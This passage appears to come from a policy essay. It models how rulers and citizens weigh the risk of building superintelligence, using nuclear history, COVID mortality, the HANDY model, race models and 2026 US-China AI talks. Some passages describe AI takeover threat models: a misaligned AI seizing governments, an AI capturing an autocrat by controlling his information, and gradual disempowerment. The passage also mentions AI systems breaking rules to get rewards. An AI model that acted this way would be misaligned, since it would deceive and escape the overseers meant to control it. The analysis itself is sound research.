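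Doubts about how much Soviet rulers cared for their people only partly explain PD-59. American war plans had always included military targets, and official guidance had listed political and military leaders among the targets since 1974. Carter's advisers also wanted options for smaller strikes because they thought an enemy might not believe a threat to destroy everything at once. According to the opening remarks at a U.S. congressional hearing in the mid-1970s, some strategists thought an earlier move towards limited war had lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

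Threatening rulers directly has dangers of its own. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's main adviser on Soviet affairs, feared that it would make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable and a crisis less stable. Leaders who think they are about to die have less reason to wait before attacking. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to end the war if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. Brown accepted that a surviving Soviet command might be needed to end a war, and said that being able to destroy it did not mean the United States would do so.

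### A catastrophe with survivors

Nuclear war is an imperfect test of shared exposure because some people would probably survive it. In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would go hungry if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Three of their cases show the range of their estimates.

| War | Soot in the atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
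|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures are for a case in which countries stop trading food. They also depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that a regional war would send much less soot that high than was assumed in earlier studies. Even in the worst case, more than a billion people would have enough to eat. Most of the deaths would come from hunger, many of them in countries that took no part in the war and whose citizens had no influence over the leaders who began it.

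Kennedy and Khrushchev did not know about nuclear winter, which scientists did not begin to study seriously until the early 1980s. They feared blast, fire and radiation, which would have reached their capitals first. Their conduct therefore shows how leaders respond to a real chance of their own deaths, but not how they would respond to a chance of human extinction.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

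Nuclear danger was also unusually easy to believe in. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what a single bomb could do to a city, and by 1962 both superpowers had tested weapons hundreds of times more powerful. Nothing comparable has demonstrated the danger of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards, but expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they see concrete evidence of it.

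The two cases also differ in what leaders could gain. In 1962, neither leader hoped to gain anything from nuclear war itself. Each wanted the other to back down, and the best result was for nobody to fire. Launching a superintelligence would create both the power and the danger.

Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles from Cuba once he saw how close war had come. A ruler who discovered that a superintelligence was misaligned might have no way to withdraw it, so the fear that made Kennedy and Khrushchev pull back in 1962 could come too late to help.

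Leaders' habit of taking risks to gain an advantage may carry over to AI more easily than their restraint. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in 1962, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. A leader who did not want war could still take that risk if they believed the other side would back down first.

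## Catastrophes that rulers or citizens survive unequally

An AI project could fail in many ways short of causing extinction, some of which might hurt a ruler badly and others hardly at all. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. Most governments survived two of their pre-AI examples, the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

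### Two ways to fail

The threshold formula needs only a small change to allow for survivable catastrophes. Let q be the share of failures that end in extinction. A person's average loss from failure is then

K = q × (loss from extinction) + (1 − q) × (loss from a survivable catastrophe)

and the risk threshold is still g / (g + K). Suppose that ruler and citizen both gain 1 from success, with no private payoff for the ruler, and both lose 10 from extinction. A survivable catastrophe costs the citizen 6, because it may kill the citizen or leave them bereaved or destitute. It costs the ruler only 1. These numbers are again illustrative.

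| Share of failures that end in extinction | Citizen's average loss | Ruler's average loss | Citizen's threshold | Ruler's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Half | 8 | 5.5 | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| A third | 7.3 | 4 | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| A tenth | 6.4 | 1.9 | 13.5% | 34.5% |
| None | 6 | 1 | 14.3% | 50.0% |

In every row, the ruler fears extinction as much as the citizen does, but the gap between them reopens because extinction is the only failure that harms the ruler much. When extinction makes up a tenth of failures, a ruler who accepts a 34.5 per cent risk of failure accepts only about a 3.5 per cent risk of death. The citizen faces the same risk of death, plus a 31 per cent chance of losing 6.

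The row for a third matches the figures Roussel and colleagues used, in which extinction makes up about 5 points of a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that ratio the ruler would accept a total risk of up to 20 per cent and the citizen up to 12 per cent, so they would disagree about a project with a 15 per cent risk.

A private payoff widens the gap further. In the earlier example, a private payoff of 4 raised the ruler's threshold to 33.3 per cent when every failure meant extinction. If only a tenth of failures cause extinction, the same payoff raises the threshold to 72.5 per cent.

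The ruler and the citizen would also disagree about which dangers to reduce. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.11 to each, but lowering the risk of a survivable catastrophe by the same amount is worth 0.07 to the citizen and only 0.02 to the ruler. A selfish ruler might therefore generously fund research on preventing extinction but neglect hospitals and power grids.

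### Who would be protected

A ruler's loss of 1 is more realistic for some disasters than for others. Grey and Segerie list attacks on infrastructure among the catastrophic risks because AI-written malware could cripple a country's banks or other essential systems. For the first few days, a head of government would have generators, guarded stores and secure communications while households lost heat, water and access to money. After some weeks the generators would need fuel and the guards would need paying, and a government that could provide neither fuel nor pay would be in trouble too. A ruler is therefore well protected against this kind of disaster, but only for a short time.

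Mass unemployment would hurt citizens first, because most live on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of American national income at around 60 per cent for more than a century. Rulers do not compete in the ordinary job market, and those who own shares in AI companies might become richer as wages fell. The danger to them is political. Unemployed voters can remove an elected leader, and Grey and Segerie write that mass unemployment could cause unrest and upheaval. An autocrat with a loyal police force would be in less danger.

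In a limited war, the people who give the orders usually stay far from the fighting. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and rulers would be well placed to be among them. But a ruler who loses a war may also lose power, as several European monarchs did in 1918, so how much a ruler loses depends heavily on who wins.

Whether rulers would be safer than citizens in an engineered pandemic is harder to judge. A ruler could isolate in a large house, have visitors tested and be first in line for a vaccine. None of this would help much if the disease spread before anyone noticed it, or if no vaccine existed. Governing also involves meeting people, so isolating would make it harder to stay in power.

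### Wealth and office in the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic provides some evidence about how much protection the powerful have. *Contributions of prior health and vaccination to inequality in COVID-19 mortality* (Milkovska, Issa and colleagues, 2026) linked tax, medical and death records for 6.6 million Dutch people over 50 who lived outside care homes. In 2021, the poorest fifth were about three times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the richest fifth. Among men, the disease killed 0.16 per cent of the poorest and 0.06 per cent of the richest.

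The researchers then estimated how much of this gap would have closed if the poorest group had been as healthy beforehand, or as widely vaccinated, as the richest. Prior health explained 67 per cent of the gap for men and 46 per cent for women, while vaccination explained 14 and 19 per cent. So the rich were safer mainly because they were healthier when the pandemic began, at least in a country where everyone must have health insurance. Better health might protect them much less against an engineered disease that also killed healthy people.

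The gap was wider among younger Swedes. Drefahl, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *A population-based cohort study of socio-demographic risk factors for COVID-19 deaths*, found that working-age people in the lowest third of incomes were more than five times as likely to die of COVID-19 in the first wave as those in the highest third. But *How did Sweden Fail the Pandemic?* finds that the poorest third also had four times the risk of dying from all other causes in the same weeks, so most of the inequality existed before the virus arrived.

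Money did not always protect people from COVID-19. In South Korea, poorer people were more likely to catch the virus, but *The Effects of Income Level on Susceptibility to COVID-19 and COVID-19 Morbidity/Mortality* reports no overall relationship between income and dying of it. A German study cited in *Social inequalities in SARS-CoV-2 infection in high income countries* found more infections in the higher occupational classes.

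None of these studies covers rulers, who, unlike rich people, have to appear in public. Politicians usually outlive the people they govern. In *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run*, which covers 11 countries, their recent death rates range from 45 per cent of the general population's in Italy to 84 per cent in Switzerland. During the pandemic, high office may have been a disadvantage. Falisse, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *Why have so many African leaders died of COVID-19?*, counted 24 national ministers and heads of state who died of the disease in the year to 6 February 2021. That was 0.60 per cent of everyone in such posts, compared with at most 0.17 per cent of men of about the same age.

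The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.087), and 17 of the 24 deaths were in Africa, where the rate was 1.33 per cent. The other seven deaths imply a rate of about 0.26 per cent elsewhere, much closer to the figure for ordinary men. Even so, there is no sign that holding office protected ministers.

Falisse and colleagues attribute ministers' general risk from Covid-19 to the job, with its indoor meetings, travel and rallies. More than 40 per cent of the African countries that held an election that year lost at least one minister to the disease, compared with 10 per cent of those that did not. Closed borders may also have contributed to the African deaths, because leaders who would normally have flown to a private clinic in Europe or Asia may have been unable to. Eswatini's prime minister, Ambrose Dlamini, who died of the disease, went only as far as South Africa for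 treatment. Donald Trump, by contrast, received experimental treatment while in office. Rulers depend for much of their protection on hospitals and airlines run by other people, and a worldwide disaster can make these unavailable when rulers need them.

Some governments changed course on COVID-19 after senior officials died. Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, had dismissed the danger and recommended prayer and herbal remedies. His chief secretary died on 19 February 2021, and many journalists suspected COVID-19. Three days later Magufuli urged people to wear masks. He died in March, officially of heart complications. In Burundi, President Pierre Nkurunziza died in June 2020 after his government had played down the epidemic. The official cause was cardiac arrest, though many suspected the virus. Within weeks his successor called the virus the country's biggest enemy.

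Burundi's new president may have changed policy anyway, so that case is weak evidence about the effect of fear. Magufuli's case is stronger evidence, because he reversed his own advice within days of a death close to him. Governments that already had strong measures, such as those of Senegal and Niger, made no substantial changes after losing ministers.

### Elites who suffer later

Protection can also delay a disaster without preventing it. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, explored this with a mathematical model of a society made up of commoners, who do all the productive work, and elites, who live on what the commoners produce. It has four equations:

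- Change in commoners = commoners' births − commoners' deaths
- Change in elites = elites' births − elites' deaths
- Change in nature = natural regrowth − what the commoners extract
- Change in stored wealth = what the commoners extract − what both groups consume

Nature regrows fastest at half its full size, and extraction rises with both the number of commoners and the amount of nature left. Each commoner receives a subsistence wage, and each member of the elite receives a multiple of that wage, which is 100 in the most unequal cases.

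In the model by Motesharrei and colleagues, everyone's pay drops by the same proportion when stored wealth falls below a certain level. Commoners go hungry at once because they have nothing to spare. An elite paid 100 times subsistence does not go hungry until it has lost 99 per cent of its pay. With the model's usual birth and death rates, the commoner population starts to shrink once pay has fallen by a third, while the elite population keeps growing until pay has fallen by more than 99 per cent.

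In one run of the model, a tiny elite joins a society that would otherwise be sustainable. Nothing seems wrong for about 500 years. Then the elites become numerous enough to drain the stored wealth, the commoners starve, and the elites die out after them because nobody is left to feed them. Nature recovers without the population ever returning. In a second run, where commoners also extract resources far too quickly, society collapses about 250 years after commoners outgrow what the land can support. The elites again outlast the commoners before starving.

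Rulers and citizens in this model share the same final outcome, yet the elites have little reason to prevent it. Motesharrei and colleagues argue that a buffer of wealth lets elites continue "business as usual", and that the long period without trouble gives them an argument against reform. A disaster that takes centuries to reach the elites also doesn't threaten current rulers personally, which further weakens the claim that they have a personal interest in preventing it.

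The anthropologist Joseph Tainter criticizes the model in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*. He objects that Motesharrei and colleagues never define collapse and that there is no evidence that elite consumption brought down any ancient society. He also points out that societies without hierarchies have collapsed. The 2014 paper uses Easter Island as a historical example, but Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, say that recent research has disproven the story of a massive population decline there. *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two* fits a successor to the model to twentieth-century data, but this does not answer Tainter's objection about the ancient cases.

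The elites' late suffering also follows directly from the model's assumption that they are paid 100 times subsistence. The model is useful for working out what such a buffer would do, but it gives no evidence that real elites have one.

Later work on the same equations suggests a remedy. Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, looked for the conditions under which both populations die out. Badoual and colleagues report that when Akhavan and Yorke let some elites fall to the status of commoners, society could sometimes avoid collapse. This resembles shared exposure because elites who fall share the commoners' hardship, but the model's elites do not make decisions. The benefit comes from paying fewer people at the higher rate. Fear of falling might also make real elites more careful, or it might make them fight harder to keep their status.

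### When rulers have more to lose

An AI takeover could reverse these positions. A misaligned AI that seized control of governments might leave most people alive and even fairly comfortable. Citizens who had little influence before might lose 2. A ruler would lose office, command and perhaps liberty, which might total 8. If a tenth of failures are extinction and the rest are takeovers of this kind, the average loss is 2.8 for the citizen and 8.2 for the ruler. The citizen would then accept a risk of up to 26.3 per cent, and the ruler only 10.9 per cent.

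The ruler's loss from a takeover would depend on how they expected to leave office otherwise. Elected leaders know they will have to leave within a few years, and most can expect a safe retirement. If such a leader lost 3 instead of 8 in a takeover, their threshold would be 21.3 per cent, not far below the citizen's. Dictators who lose power often face exile, prison or death, so they have much more reason to fear a takeover.

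The historian Yuval Noah Harari says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. He reasons that power in a democracy is spread among legislators, judges, regional governments and the press, so an AI would have to manipulate or bypass all of them. In a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one person, who is probably already suspicious of everyone else. Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news of Rome. Sejanus gained much of the emperor's power by controlling what Tiberius heard.

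Tiberius eventually discovered the danger and had Sejanus killed. An autocrat who distrusted an AI adviser could switch it off if the police, the army and the tax office could still work without it. Harari's argument is therefore strongest for a dictator who has already automated much of the government. It also concerns how easily an AI could capture a state, and a sufficiently capable AI could still capture a democracy, even if that were harder.

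Autocrats may go ahead despite this danger, because AI also offers them a great deal. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* describes how they use it to watch, target and crush dissenters. If success brought the ruler in this example a private payoff of 4, the ruler's threshold would rise from 10.9 to 37.9 per cent, above the citizen's 26.3 per cent. A payoff of about 1.9 would make the two thresholds equal.

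A real project might risk both kinds of survivable failure. Suppose that a tenth of failures are extinction, and the rest are split equally between disasters that mainly hurt citizens and takeovers that mainly hurt rulers. The thresholds are then close, at 17.9 per cent for the citizen and 16.5 per cent for the ruler, but the two would have different safety priorities. Preventing one percentage point of the disasters is worth 0.07 to the citizen and 0.02 to the ruler, while preventing one point of takeovers is worth 0.03 to the citizen and 0.09 to the ruler. They might therefore both approve the project but disagree about whether to spend its safety budget on vaccines or on protecting the government from its own AI.

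### Losing control by degrees

A takeover might also happen so slowly that no ruler recognises it as one. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears, even if no AI plots against anyone.

States depend on citizens in at least three ways. They need taxpayers, and a government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and productive. They need soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it. They also need people to write, interpret and apply the law, which leaves room for judgment and mercy. AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence by producing most of the taxable income, running surveillance and weapons, and drafting laws too complicated for anyone to follow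 without help.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments can become less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and other important groups.

A ruler would have good reasons to replace human administrators with AI. AI administrators could be cheaper and faster, and if the government could control them, they would not take bribes, build up rival centres of power or disobey on principle. A ruler who declined these advantages might fall behind a foreign rival who accepted them. Each replacement would strengthen the ruler's position at home while reducing the citizens' influence.

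For the same reasons, the ruler might notice the danger late. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like good government, with less crime, higher revenue and better public services. Politicians would still sign the laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them. The same systems would write the ruler's reports that everything was under control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in making policy. This could help, but a ruler who was still benefiting from the change would have little reason to look closely.

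Kulveit and colleagues think rulers could eventually lose control. They describe states in which important decisions are disconnected from "citizens and even politicians" because the systems making them are too fast and complex to supervise. In a more extreme version, the state treats human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk and removes people from the process. Wealth might not protect the old elite either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

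This last step is less certain than the earlier ones. The comparison with rentier states supports the claim that rulers can stop needing citizens, but the rulers of oil states have often kept firm control of the oil. Unlike oil, AI would give advice and make decisions, so the comparison cannot settle what would happen to the rulers. A cautious ruler might keep power for a long time by insisting on understanding every important decision. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this caution puts a state at a competitive disadvantage, because a state that waits for human approval acts more slowly than one that does not. The size of that disadvantage is unknown.

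If they are right, citizens lose influence early, while rulers first gain it and lose it later. A ruler who expects to retire in ten years may leave before that loss, much as the elites in HANDY can die comfortably before the famine reaches them. A young autocrat who hopes to rule for 40 years has more reason to worry.

### Obedient AI in a ruler's hands

In its early stages, gradual disempowerment may be hard to distinguish from a ruler deliberately using AI against citizens, because both could involve automated surveillance and policing. They differ in whether the AI keeps obeying the ruler. If it does, the ruler stays in control, and most of the freedom that citizens lose becomes power for the ruler.

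Shared exposure does not protect citizens here, because the ruler sees the outcome as a gain. In the threshold formula it is part of the ruler's private payoff, but for citizens it is another bad outcome, and possibly a likely one. Every citizen might therefore have good reason to oppose a project even if it were certain not to cause extinction.

This also limits how far rulers and citizens agree about safety. Both benefit from research that stops an AI from pursuing its own goals, but the same research could make the AI a more reliable tool of repression. Citizens would want limits on the orders it would follow, while a ruler who hoped to stay in power for life would want those limits removed. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove as an existential risk, alongside extinction, although such a regime would be a success for its ruler.

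## When refusing the gamble also threatens the ruler

The calculations so far have assumed that a ruler who declines to build superintelligence keeps life as it is. A real ruler who declined might lose an election, fall to a coup or watch a rival state build the system first. Let L be what a person loses by refusing, compared with life today. Refusing is then worth −L instead of zero, so the person should accept the gamble if

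(1 − p) × g − p × K > −L

and the risk threshold becomes

p* = (g + L) / (g + K)

In the table, everyone gains 1 from success and loses 10 from extinction, and nobody receives a private payoff.

| Cost of refusing (L) | Risk threshold (p*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 18.2% |
| 5 | 54.5% |
| 10 | Any risk short of certainty |

A citizen who would lose 1 by refusing accepts a risk of up to 18.2 per cent, while a ruler who would lose 5 accepts up to 54.5 per cent, even though both gain the same from success and lose the same from extinction. When the loss from refusing (L) equals the loss from extinction (K), either would accept any risk.

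A cost of refusing also raises the threshold more than a private payoff of the same size. In the running example, a payoff of 4 raised it to 33.3 per cent, while a refusal cost of 4 raises it to 45.5 per cent. The ruler collects the payoff only if the project succeeds, but avoids the cost of refusing by going ahead, whatever the outcome.

### Gambling for resurrection

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke argue that a leader who is losing a war and expects their own people to remove them for it has a reason to fight on. A worse defeat would bring the leader no worse punishment, and a lucky victory might save their career.

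Suppose a dictator sees a 90 per cent chance that rivals at home will overthrow and kill them, and believes that a loyal superintelligence would prevent it. L is then 9, and the dictator accepts a risk of extinction of up to 90.9 per cent. Citizens who don't care who rules them accept up to 9.1 per cent. If a successful coup would make them better off by 0.5, refusing is worth 0.45 more to them on average, and they accept only up to 5 per cent. An AI disaster would kill the dictator along with everyone else, but the dictator expects to die soon anyway, much as Castro expected an invasion to destroy him in 1962.

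An elected leader who can expect a pension and a book contract has a much smaller L. A safe place of exile might also reduce the dictator's L, which would make the dictator more cautious without changing any of their beliefs about AI.

### Losing to a rival state

The more common argument for taking the risk is that another country will build superintelligence if this one doesn't. What refusing costs then depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead (r), how likely the rival's system is to kill everyone (q), and what a person would lose if the rival succeeded and dominated the world (D):

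L = r × [q × K + (1 − q) × D]

Extinction caused by the rival's system is as bad for the citizen as for the ruler. Domination may be less bad for the citizen, because the victor might imprison the ruler but leave most citizens in their homes and jobs. In the next table, domination is a loss of 8 for the ruler and 1 for the citizen, and the rival's system has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone.

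| Chance that the rival builds it if this state refuses | Citizen's threshold | Ruler's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| 50% | 21.8% | 47.3% |
| 100% | 34.5% | 85.5% |

An agreement that reliably stopped the rival would return both people to the first row, where their interests coincide. Without one, shared exposure can encourage a race. If the rival were certain to build, its 20 per cent risk would raise both thresholds to 27.3 per cent, even if nobody lost anything from domination. Each country may also think it is the careful one and conclude that building first would protect everyone.

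In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepts a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent risk of something it considers equally bad. If that 20 per cent is all loss of control by a Chinese system, ruler and citizen agree that building is safer. They disagree if it is all Chinese dominance, and dominance is as bad as death for the ruler but only a fifth as bad for the citizen. A citizen who cares only about avoiding these harms would then accept at most a 4 per cent risk of losing control, and so would oppose the project.

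#### Better dead than red

During the Cold War, some Americans used the slogan "better dead than red" to say they would prefer death in a nuclear war to life under communism. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the slogan to AI, warning that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

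Taken literally, the slogan means that D is at least as large as K. It still does not justify every risk, because the rival may not win if the ruler refuses the gamble. If domination is as bad as death but refusing brings only a 20 per cent chance of domination, L is 2 and the threshold is 27.3 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. This deterrence would lower r and weaken the case for racing.

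The slogan is also implausible for most citizens. More than a billion people have lived under communist governments, and few have treated their lives as worse than death. Rulers have better reason to believe it, so a ruler who says defeat would be worse than death for the nation may be describing mainly their own prospects. Even rulers' fates after defeat vary, however. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the Allies hanged its wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo, but let Emperor Hirohito keep his throne.

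### Models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the system, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The less careful the winner was, the more likely the system is to ruin everyone. The model includes a measure of enmity, or how much a team minds another team's safe victory. At the highest enmity, a team considers losing as bad as the disaster, so D equals K and the team would take any risk to win.

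In that model, greater enmity and better information about rivals' progress both make a disaster more likely. But the disaster can never be worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so the model leaves out the possibility that a state fears extinction more than defeat.

Katzke and Futerman allow for that fear and call the race a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues report that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation have since combined the two approaches. Their model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), takes account of what states earn from AI along the way, how costly they think it will be and when they expect it to arrive.

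#### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses puts safety first, which slows it down, but it can still win. The winner's system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control and ruining both states if the winner raced, and no such risk if it paused.

A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Uncontrolled superintelligence costs C, measured relative to the value of a safe win. With s as a state's own level of safety and s′ as its rival's (1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing), a strategy is worth

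chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C]

Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-take-all contest (W = 1) and both are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C). This is more than the 0.5 it would get if both paused, as long as C is below about 1.6.

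Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive. It cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. A state should pause on its own only if C is above about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race, even if they know that the race may ruin them.
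- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses, but the weaker one races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states find it rational to pause.

Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following ranges.

| Situation | Both race if C is | In between | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Below 1.6 | Trust | Above 8.9 |
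| Equal states, with a smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | Below 0.8 | Trust | Above 5.9 |
| Equal states, less sure that superintelligence is possible | Below 0.8 | Trust | Above 2.2 |
| One state has an 88% chance of winning if both pause | Below 1.4 | Subversion | Above 3.6 |

The winner's advantage may be smaller than racing states believe. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived, and that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from an enemy with superintelligence. A state that kept its nuclear deterrent would have less to fear from coming second.

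The model assumes that pausing removes the risk completely, which favours moratoriums. A pause that left a 5 per cent risk would be less attractive. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make pausing rational in fewer cases, and they note that a state that lost the first race might later build its own system.

### When ruler and citizen have different stakes in the race

All these models give each competitor a single set of interests, but Roussel and colleagues' formulas can just as well describe a person. If a person's own side winning safely counts as 1 and the rival winning safely counts as 0, the cost of uncontrolled AI for that person is

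C = (K − D) / (g + D)

A person with a lot to lose from defeat has a low C, because losing to the rival already takes them much of the way to the worst outcome. A large prize also lowers C. The table applies the thresholds for equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with K = 10 for everyone.

| Person | Gain from winning (g) | Loss if the rival wins (D) | C | Wants to pause if the rival pauses? |
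|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Ruler with a private payoff | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | No, narrowly |
| Ruler who fears defeat | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | No |
| Ruler with both | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | No |

The citizens of both countries are in the Trust world, so they would support a moratorium if they believed the other side would keep it. If both rulers have the stakes in any of the last three rows, they race anyway, and better verification would not stop them. One such ruler is enough to start a race. Once that ruler's country is racing, the other country's citizens want to race too, because their C of 4.5 is well below the 8.9 at which pausing alone makes sense.

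The disagreement can also appear when one country is far ahead. If the leading country has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, its citizens would want to pause even against a racing rival, because their C is above 1.4, but a ruler with a C of 0.8 would not.

Two things could bring a ruler who fears defeat into the Trust world. First, the ruler might have more to lose from extinction than the citizen does. Raising this ruler's K from 10 to 15, as in the earlier example of a ruler who enjoys life more, raises C to about 1.7. Second, the ruler might have less to fear from losing to the rival. With K still at 10, the ruler would be willing to pause alongside the rival once D fell below about 3.2. If the ruler believed a rival's promise to leave the existing government in power, that promise could therefore be as useful as new evidence that AI is dangerous.

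Roussel and colleagues think that people see losing control as increasingly harmful. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling was done by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also cite government actions, including President Biden's 2023 order that AI developers share safety test results and a declaration on AI risk by 28 countries the same year. The polling covers citizens, and the evidence about rulers is weaker, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

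### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington during Xi's state visit in late September 2026. Trump wrote beforehand that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

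The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI of every kind, so they need not be limited to superintelligence. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

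Chinese participants seem to have wanted more detail. *What will the US–China AI dialogue discuss in November?*, by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, quotes people close to the talks as saying that time was short in September and that specific issues would wait for the next round. It suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They could then settle what each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

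#### Whether the dialogue has met

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within the September trade talks, just before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next was due in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as forthcoming and said that nobody had announced who would staff the warning channel.

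Trump and Xi discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there appears to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue that month. Before the trip, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

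#### The Shenzhen understanding

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for superintelligence but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

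Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI extends one from November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

#### Shared danger or continued competition

These agreements somewhat support the idea that a shared danger brings rivals together. The two governments disagree about trade, chips and rare earths, yet both want to hear quickly if the other loses control of a model. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

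But neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same day, China's foreign ministry criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" when asked about an American AI supply agreement with nine countries (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: China and the US are in communication about the leaders' meeting*). In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their commitment to competing makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

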